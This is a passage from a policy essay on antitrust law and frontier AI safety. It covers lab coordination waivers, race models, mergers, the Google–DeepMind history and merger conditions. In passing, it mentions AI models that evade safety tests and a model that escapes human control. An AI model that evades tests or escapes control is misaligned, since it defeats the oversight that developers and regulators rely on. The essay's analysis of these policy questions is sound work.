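The most common answer on the Chamber's panel was to refuse an exemption but welcome guidance from the agencies. In December 2024, the FTC and DOJ withdrew their joint guidelines on collaborations among competitors, which had described some "safety zones" for harmless projects. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, voted against the withdrawal, so his suspicion of a waiver does not mean he opposes guidance. The agencies have since opened a public inquiry into new guidelines, and several of the submissions ask for protection for AI safety work, according to Felstead.

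Labs can also ask the antitrust agencies about a specific plan. The DOJ states in a business review letter whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement, and the FTC issues advisory opinions. Both agencies can respond quickly when officials want to. In March 2020 they promised to answer requests about covid projects within seven days.

A letter would work well for the shared test result. The labs could describe exactly what they would send one another, and the DOJ could insist that they leave out launch dates. Officials can also withdraw or amend guidance much more easily than Congress can repeal a law, which helps when the technology changes every few months.

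But a letter from the DOJ does not bind judges, state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, so the subscribers could have sued even if the labs had held one. Such a letter would give little protection to an agreed release date, the arrangement that most needs it. One expert on the panel also objected to letting agencies weigh competition against safety at all, arguing that once they accept one outside goal, supporters of many others will ask for the same treatment.

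### The charge that it is a cartel in disguise

In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse". Their suspicion has precedent. One of the Chamber's experts noted that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that kept competitors out.

A cartel can also work without raising prices. Suppose three labs would each spend $5 billion (an invented figure) to rush out a new model, mainly to stop their customers from leaving for the other two. If all three agree to wait six months, none loses customers to the others, and each can delay the spending. Their customers pay the same price for an older model, and to an outsider the agreement would look just like a slowdown for safety.

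The timing adds to the suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Karpf agrees that a commercial race could lead to the worst outcomes, but he objects to letting the industry police itself. So does Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor as FTC chair, who called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" and wanted Congress to act (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026).

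The labs could reply that a company can have a selfish reason to ask for something that is also a good idea. If the danger is real, Anthropic's profit from a slowdown would not reduce it. Anthropic's offer to admit evaluators is also some evidence against collusion, because a company planning to collude would not normally invite outsiders to watch. But evaluators who check whether a model is safe would not necessarily notice if the labs used the same meetings to divide up customers. The objection is strongest against a waiver that lets labs meet with no official present, which is how Constantin describes Amodei's request.

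### An exemption or a mandate from Congress

Congress could address some of these worries by writing the conditions into a statute. Felstead suggests two models. The first, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, guarantees that courts will judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason and limits plaintiffs to their actual losses rather than triple damages. It excludes agreements that restrict output, so it could cover the shared test result but not the release date. Felstead would amend it to allow restrictions that demonstrably reduce a specific risk, through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. The second, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats. A similar exemption for information about dangerous AI capabilities would let companies warn each other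 but not agree to slow development.

The Defense Production Act provides a precedent for a stronger exemption. It lets companies coordinate through a voluntary agreement that the government sponsors and supervises, and use that agreement as a defence in an antitrust case. The Federal Emergency Management Agency set one up in 2020 so that medical suppliers could work together during the pandemic. A version for AI could require an official at every meeting and let an outside body decide when a pause begins and ends.

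Almost nobody on the Chamber's panel wanted Congress to write an exemption. The experts feared it would be incoherent, driven by short-term politics, or soon out of date. A law that defined a dangerous model by today's tests could be useless in two years, and companies that relied on the exemption would lobby to keep it.

Congress could avoid the antitrust problem by ordering labs to stop when a model crosses a specified threshold. Companies that obey a law are not conspiring, so the labs would need no waiver. Felstead, writing in June, considers this the cleanest solution but also the least likely in the near term. A company can already delay all of its own models without an agreement, and a mandate would require every lab to do so at once.

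Amodei has moved toward legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier. A mandate would take the decision away from the labs, which should satisfy those who object mainly to self-regulation. It would not satisfy Ferguson if the rules were expensive enough to keep new companies out. Congress could reduce that problem by applying the rules only to the most capable models, as Anthropic says it prefers, but a start-up that built one would then face the full cost just as it began to compete with the leading labs.

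## Whether blocking integration lowers or raises AI risk

The AI labs that asked for an antitrust waiver wanted permission to race less. Two labs that merged would stop racing each other without needing a waiver, so people worried about AI safety might welcome a deal that a competition authority wants to stop. But the same deal would make one company more powerful and leave fewer outsiders to check its work. Which effect matters more depends largely on which companies are the buyer and the target.

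### Deals that add a lab

The racing argument depends on a deal removing a competitor. Most of the AI deals that authorities have examined were at least partly vertical. Vertical deals don't necessarily reduce the number of labs, and can even increase it. Frontier models cost so much to train that Microsoft's money probably kept OpenAI in the race, and Amazon's and Google's money probably did the same for Anthropic. If authorities had blocked these investments, there might now be fewer frontier labs, or the same labs with different investors.

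Acqui-hires are harder to classify. When Microsoft hired the Inflection team, one small lab dropped out, but Microsoft gained the core of a new AI division, so the number of companies trying to build advanced models may not have changed.

Blocking a merger between two leading labs would preserve a competitor in the AI race, but blocking a cloud company's investment in a new lab might prevent that lab from competing. Anyone who wants fewer labs in the race should therefore oppose some deals that the racing argument seems to favour, such as investments in new labs.

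### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the racing argument mathematically. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level.

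A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". If e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and if e is 0, it doesn't care who wins.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose all n teams have chosen the same safety level, s, and one considers lowering its level by 0.01. Its chance of winning rises by 0.01/µ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut adds 0.01 to the risk of disaster. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(en), or at complete safety if that formula gives more than 1.

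With µ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2. Each of the five expects to win only one time in five, so it seldom pays for its own carelessness, but it gains as much as before from cutting a corner. The formulas for all three versions of the model give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows (µ = 1, e = 1) | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
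| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% |

Adding teams can lower risk rather than raise it if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3.0% for two teams and 1.3% for five. This is because only weak teams take risks in this version, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

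Enmity can matter as much as the number of teams. If enmity (e) falls from 1 to 0.5 in the simplest case, the risk falls from 80% to 60% with five teams and from 50% to zero with two. Vertical deals might reduce risk by lowering enmity. Google owns 13.4% of Anthropic, so it loses less if Anthropic gets ahead of it than if OpenAI does. Armstrong and colleagues did not consider shareholdings, but recommended building trust, sharing technology and encouraging groups to merge.

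The effect also depends on which teams merge. When everyone's capability is known, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e. A merger that lengthened the lead would let the leader be more careful. If the second and third teams merged and nearly caught up, the leader would cut its precautions, even though there would be one fewer team.

These percentages come from invented inputs and are not forecasts. The model also assumes that the race has one winner and that only the winner can cause a disaster. An article in Lawfare objects to the first assumption, arguing that AI competition has no finish line and that rivals quickly copy a leader's work. If that is right, labs have less reason to race than the model implies. The second assumption probably makes extra teams look safer than they are, since a lab in third place can also lose control of an AI system.

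### What later models add

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same resources among more firms leads them to favor speed, which raises the risk of catastrophe. Above a certain number of firms, all of them keep racing even though each expects to be worse off if it succeeds. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, they keep racing because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part.

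The same model applies to the argument that a rich partner gives a lab money for safety work. In the model, extra resources always speed up development. Some of the money can also make development safer when there are few firms, but it makes the race more dangerous when there are many. Large investments in several competing labs could therefore raise the risk even if a similar investment in one of two labs would lower it.

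*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses one model to compare how several policies would change the risk of AI catastrophe. It assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe when three labs are racing, a figure taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project.

| Situation | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 75% (assumed) |
| Four or five labs racing | 81% |
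| Two labs racing | 53% |
| Three labs, with a head start half as decisive | 49% |
| Three labs, one of which almost stops capability research | 57% |
| Three labs, each using 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5% | 54% |
| Three labs under the common speed limit that suits them best as a group | 6% |

In this illustration, going from five labs to four changes nothing, because the labs are already racing as fast as they can. Going from three to two helps a good deal, but much less than a common limit on speed. The three-to-two comparison also overstates the benefit of a merger, because Gan gives every lab its own computing power, so removing the third lab also removes its chips. After a real merger, the combined company would keep them.

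Gan finds that halving the importance of a head start reduces the risk slightly more than removing one of the three labs, which supports ordinary competition policy. If customers can easily switch to a better model that arrives later, labs gain less from being first and have less reason to hurry. An authority that stopped a cloud company from tying customers to its partner's models might therefore slow the race without removing a lab, though Gan does not test any such policy.

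Economists disagree about whether the risk of catastrophe alone would make labs slow down. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), this risk enters every player's calculation in the same way and cancels out, so a bigger catastrophe doesn't deter anyone. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) is more hopeful. It models two firms that can speed up or pause at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. Both firms race when the risk is low, but when it is high enough, racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium, and each firm can hold back out of self-interest, without a merger or an agreement.

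That restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide what they have built, because a firm that abandons it can gain a longer lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite, that knowing more about rivals makes a race more dangerous. In their model, teams choose a safety level once and cannot respond to each other later. AI labs adjust their plans all the time, so the newer model seems more realistic on this point.

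Competition can also make firms too slow to release a product. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that decide whether to release a product now or test it first. They may rush if the first to release wins more customers. But when tests reveal little, each may wait for the other to release first and reveal whether the technology is safe. If the two firms merged, they might release sooner, because they would have no rival to wait for.

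### Sharing safety information and supervising fewer firms

A merged company can share safety findings between its teams without worrying about antitrust law or giving secrets to a competitor. If one team discovers how its model evades a test, the other can check its own model the same day. But competitors may never hear of it. Labs can already share most test results lawfully, so a merger mainly helps with information they would otherwise keep secret for commercial reasons.

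Fewer firms should also be easier to supervise. An inspectorate with 30 experts could assign ten to each of three labs, but only three to each of ten labs. *On Labs and Fabs* (Aguirre, 2024), which maps the links among 25 companies in the AI supply chain, adds that concentration could make it easier to agree on industry standards. Integrated companies may also be better at meeting strict security rules.

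Aguirre warns that vertical integration could hide information from regulators. When a lab rents computing power from another company, there is a contract, a bill and a supplier that can report an unusually large training run. Google can train a model on its own chips in its own data centres without any outside company knowing. With more integration, regulators would have fewer firms to watch but would depend more on what each one chose to disclose.

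*Compute & Antitrust* (2022), by Haydn Belfield and Shin-Shin Hua, examines competition law across the computing hardware supply chain, from chip design to cloud services. Aguirre credits them with pointing out that antitrust can affect or complement rules for frontier AI. Antitrust and safety regulation can also conflict. A safety regulator might prefer to have only three large cloud companies to check, while a competition authority would worry that they could overcharge everyone else.

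Concentration does not always improve safety. Although a merger between two cloud companies would leave a regulator with fewer sellers to supervise, a merger between a cloud company and an AI lab would remove an independent seller that could report on the lab.

### The Copperweld doctrine and the incentive to merge

Antitrust law treats a decision inside one company differently from an agreement between two. The leading US case is *Copperweld Corp. v. Independence Tube Corp.* (1984). Copperweld had bought Regal, a maker of steel tubing. A former Regal manager then founded a competing firm and ordered a tubing mill. Copperweld sent the mill's supplier a warning letter, the supplier backed out, and the new firm opened nine months late. A jury found that Copperweld had conspired with Regal, its own subsidiary, and awarded about $2.5 million in damages, which the law tripled.

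The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the decision, holding that a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary cannot conspire under Section 1 of the Sherman Act because they have "a complete unity of interest". The Court did not decide whether this rule applies when a parent owns only part of another company. In 2010 it refused similar protection to a venture through which American football teams jointly licensed their trademarks, as Corporate Counsel Business Journal's *The Majority-Owned Venture* explains.

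Two independent AI labs that agree to delay a release risk breaking antitrust law, but if one company owns both, the same delay is an ordinary product decision. Strict rules on cooperation, combined with lenient merger review, could therefore in principle push labs that want to coordinate on safety into merging.

In practice, the pressure to merge seems weak. The Supreme Court stressed in *Copperweld* that buying control of a company is always open to antitrust review, and a merger of two leading labs would probably face a serious challenge. Authorities have been easier on partnerships and acqui-hires. The App Association's *M&A Review in the AI Era* (2026), a trade group's case for faster reviews, notes that the CMA cleared every such AI deal it investigated between 2023 and 2025. But a minority stake like Amazon's in Anthropic leaves the two companies separate, so *Copperweld* does not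 protect them. No company in the cases described so far appears to have said that it chose to merge because it could not lawfully cooperate on safety.

A merger is also a clumsy way to coordinate a delay. It permanently ends all competition between the two labs, including on price, and does not restrain a third lab. A government that wanted labs to slow down would lose less competition by permitting a narrow agreement on safety than by approving a merger. Gan similarly thinks the model supports treating limits on the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that an exemption would be harmless.

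### Google and DeepMind

Google's purchase of DeepMind, a London AI lab, provides the longest record of how integration affects a safety-focused lab. Google bought it in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. DeepMind had few sales, and no competition authority appears to have reviewed the deal. According to press reports at the time, the founders made Google promise to set up an ethics board to oversee the technology.

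Google never published the names of the board's members or any of its decisions, so outsiders cannot tell whether it ever restrained anyone. DeepMind's managers later spent years asking for more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that they had proposed a nonprofit-like legal structure because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI, and that Google had refused.

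A more open safeguard didn't last either. In 2016 DeepMind appointed a panel of outsiders to review its work with British hospitals, and the panel published critical reports. Google announced in 2018 that it would take over the health team, and the panel ended. Google may have had ordinary reasons for reorganising the work, but a check that the owner can abolish protects least when the owner wants to change direction.

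Google also gave DeepMind enough money and computing power to spend years on research without a popular product, and in 2019 it waived about $1.5 billion of DeepMind's debt. An independent DeepMind might have had to sell something much sooner. This is probably the best evidence that a rich owner can protect a lab from commercial pressure.

The protection weakened when ChatGPT threatened Google's main business. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI group, and said this would speed up its progress. Because Google already owned both teams, they had little reason to race each other, and under *Copperweld* an antitrust authority could not challenge the merger as an agreement between competitors. The merger let Google pool their staff and chips for the race against OpenAI.

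Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind did not permanently reduce the number of AI labs. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 partly because they did not want Google to control the most advanced AI. The number of teams is fixed in the race model, but in practice people alarmed by a merger can start another lab.

It is hard to say whether blocking Google's purchase of DeepMind would have made AI safer. Facebook had reportedly tried to buy DeepMind too, so the lab might just have had a different owner. Separating DeepMind from Google now would free the lab from having to defend Google's search business, but the lab would need its own revenue, and Google would probably build a new lab to replace it.

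### Concentrated power and common points of failure

The race models leave out one of the main reasons to block integration. In these models, a project succeeds if the AI does what its makers want. But a few executives with a very capable and obedient AI could use it to dominate markets, influence elections or escape the law. A merger between leading labs increases that risk even if it makes an accident less likely.

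Vertical deals can also concentrate power. A company that owns the chips, the data centres, the leading model and the software that businesses use could be hard for even a government to resist. Blocking one deal does only a little to prevent this, since the largest technology companies already own most of these. Blocking a deal would help more if the deal gave one of them the last important part it lacked.

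Another reason to keep companies separate is that one bug in a shared system could disrupt everyone who relies on it. Choi and colleagues also find that firms with similar technologies are more likely to race to release, because a firm whose own product proves safe can expect its rival's to be safe too, so it gains more by reaching customers first.

Whether separate systems are safer depends on the kind of failure. If two AI systems each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same year is 0.01%. A hospital with a backup is therefore much safer than one that relies on a single system. But the chance that at least one fails is about 2%, so if a single failure could be catastrophic, as with a model that escapes human control, two systems are nearly twice as dangerous as one.

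The case for blocking integration is stronger for failures that users can survive by switching to another system, such as outages, than for loss of control. Separate ownership doesn't guarantee independent systems, because two labs may use the same chips, rent from the same cloud company and copy the same training methods.

### Refusing a partner and keeping outside checks

An independent lab can refuse a partner's demand to release a model early, but only if it can manage without that partner. Legal independence alone was not enough for OpenAI's board in the November 2023 crisis. Blocking a takeover preserves a lab's right to refuse but does not give it another source of chips.

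Blocking a deal could make a lab less careful if the lab then fell behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that when pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, falling behind drove the unsafe choices. People playing a game have far less at stake than a lab's managers, who also answer to staff, investors and the law. Still, an authority should ask whether a lab would be short of money or computing power without the deal.

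A slow clearance can do some of the damage of a ban, as the App Association argues. The association, which represents small technology companies that want faster reviews, reports that significant US merger investigations lasted 12.3 months on average in 2025. A lab that waits a year for money may miss a generation of models.

The argument for blocking is strongest when the target is an outside evaluator or a supplier of safety tools. Such a purchase does not reduce the number of labs in the race, so it has none of the benefits that fewer teams bring in the race models. It could make other labs reluctant to share sensitive information with the target, as Google's reported retreat from Scale AI suggests. The buyer could also keep the best tools for itself. A rich owner's money might help an evaluator do better work, but the evaluator could also get funding from grants, government contracts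 or several labs at once.

### Evidence from hospitals and nuclear plants

Nobody has measured how mergers between AI labs affect safety, because there have been so few, but hospitals have merged often enough to allow a proper comparison. *Changes in Quality of Care after Hospital Mergers and Acquisitions* (Beaulieu, Dafny and colleagues, 2020) compared changes at 246 American hospitals that other hospitals or hospital groups acquired between 2009 and 2013 with changes at 1,986 hospitals that kept the same owner. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes trends that affect both groups.

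Patients' ratings of their care fell modestly at the acquired hospitals, equivalent to a drop from the 50th to about the 41st percentile. Death rates and readmissions within 30 days did not change significantly. The acquired hospitals followed recommended procedures more often, but most of that improvement came before the acquisitions, so it isn't clear that the acquisitions caused it. The fall in ratings came largely from hospitals whose buyers had poor ratings themselves, which suggests that an authority should look at the buyer's record.

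Other studies are more favourable to mergers. *Quality of Care Before and After Mergers and Acquisitions of Rural Hospitals* (Jiang, Fingar and colleagues, 2021) compared 172 merged rural hospitals with 266 that stayed independent. Deaths from heart attacks, heart failure, strokes and pneumonia fell more at the merged hospitals. Small rural hospitals may have had more to gain from a larger partner's staff and equipment. Similarly, a struggling AI lab might gain more from being bought than a well-funded lab would.

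The hospital evidence is a good reason to doubt general promises that a merger will improve quality, but it is much less informative about racing. Hospitals do not compete to be first with a dangerous technology, and a mistake at one hospital rarely harms people elsewhere. Researchers can also count deaths at thousands of hospitals, whereas a catastrophic AI accident might happen once or never.

Nuclear power resembles AI more closely in that its worst accidents are rare and hurt outsiders. From the late 1990s, utilities with regulated prices transferred about half of America's commercial reactors to companies that sold electricity in competitive markets. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found that safety improved afterward, although critics had feared that the new owners would neglect it to save money.

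An earlier version of the study, in *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics* (Hausman 2013), gives detailed estimates, also from a difference-in-differences comparison. Unplanned power changes fell by 17%, fires by 46% and serious enforcement actions by 35%. The estimates are imprecise, but they rule out moderate increases in these events. The likely reason for the declines is that an unsafe plant often has to shut down. A regulated utility could pass some of the cost of a shutdown on to its customers, while the new owners lost the income.

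For AI, the nuclear study mainly shows that commercial pressure need not damage safety. It also gives some support for separating companies, since safety did not get worse when utilities gave up their plants. But price regulation ended at about the same time, so the improvement may have had little to do with separation. Nuclear operators also face regular federal inspections. A lab can keep selling a model with a hidden danger, so it may lose nothing until the danger becomes obvious. And Hausman could measure fires and shutdowns but not the risk of a meltdown, which matters most for the comparison with AI.

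### Conditions instead of a ban

An authority could try to keep a deal's benefits and limit its dangers by approving it with conditions. When a large company buys a lab, guaranteed testing by outsiders and the lab's right to delay a release seem especially useful conditions. As with any remedy, the authority would first have to find a competition concern.

Guaranteed testing is the easier condition to write. The buyer would have to give a named evaluator access to each major model before release, for long enough to run its tests, and could not choose or dismiss the evaluator alone. Six AI and chip companies, including Google, Anthropic and Nvidia, made a similar promise in September 2026, when they signed a White House accord that calls for an external auditor and an independent board committee at each company. As Gan notes, the accord is voluntary and has no penalties. A merger condition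 could make a signatory's promise enforceable.

Testing alone does not stop a release, so the right to delay one matters more, but that right would also be harder to protect. Suppose a cloud company buys a lab whose safety committee can hold back any model for 90 days. If each day costs the owner $5 million (an invented figure), a full delay costs $450 million. The owner would have a strong reason to appoint agreeable people to the committee, cut its staff or give the lab fewer chips afterward. The condition would therefore have to cover appointments, budgets and computing power, and someone outside the company would have to enforce it. OpenAI's safety committee at least has the attorneys general as outside enforcers, which DeepMind's ethics board lacked, as far as anyone knows.

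A right to delay at one lab would also have only a limited effect on a race. In Gan's illustration, one lab almost stops capability research, its two rivals slow down only partly, and the industry gets 27% of the benefit of a common limit. A 90-day delay is a far smaller step. It could still prevent an accident with the delayed model, which may be reason enough to want it.

Approving a takeover with conditions makes more sense than banning it when the lab being bought badly needs money or computing power, because a ban could leave the lab weaker and more desperate. Conditions work less well when the company being bought is an evaluator. An authority can order the evaluator to treat its customers equally, but they may still not trust it. Scale AI lost Google as a customer despite its own promises of independence.

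A ban is simpler to enforce than a condition, since nobody has to supervise a lab for ten years. But it stops only the deal under review. A cloud company barred from buying a lab can still offer it a large computing contract that includes revenue targets and early access to the lab's models. That contract could give the company much of the influence it wanted, and the antitrust authority might have no power to review it.
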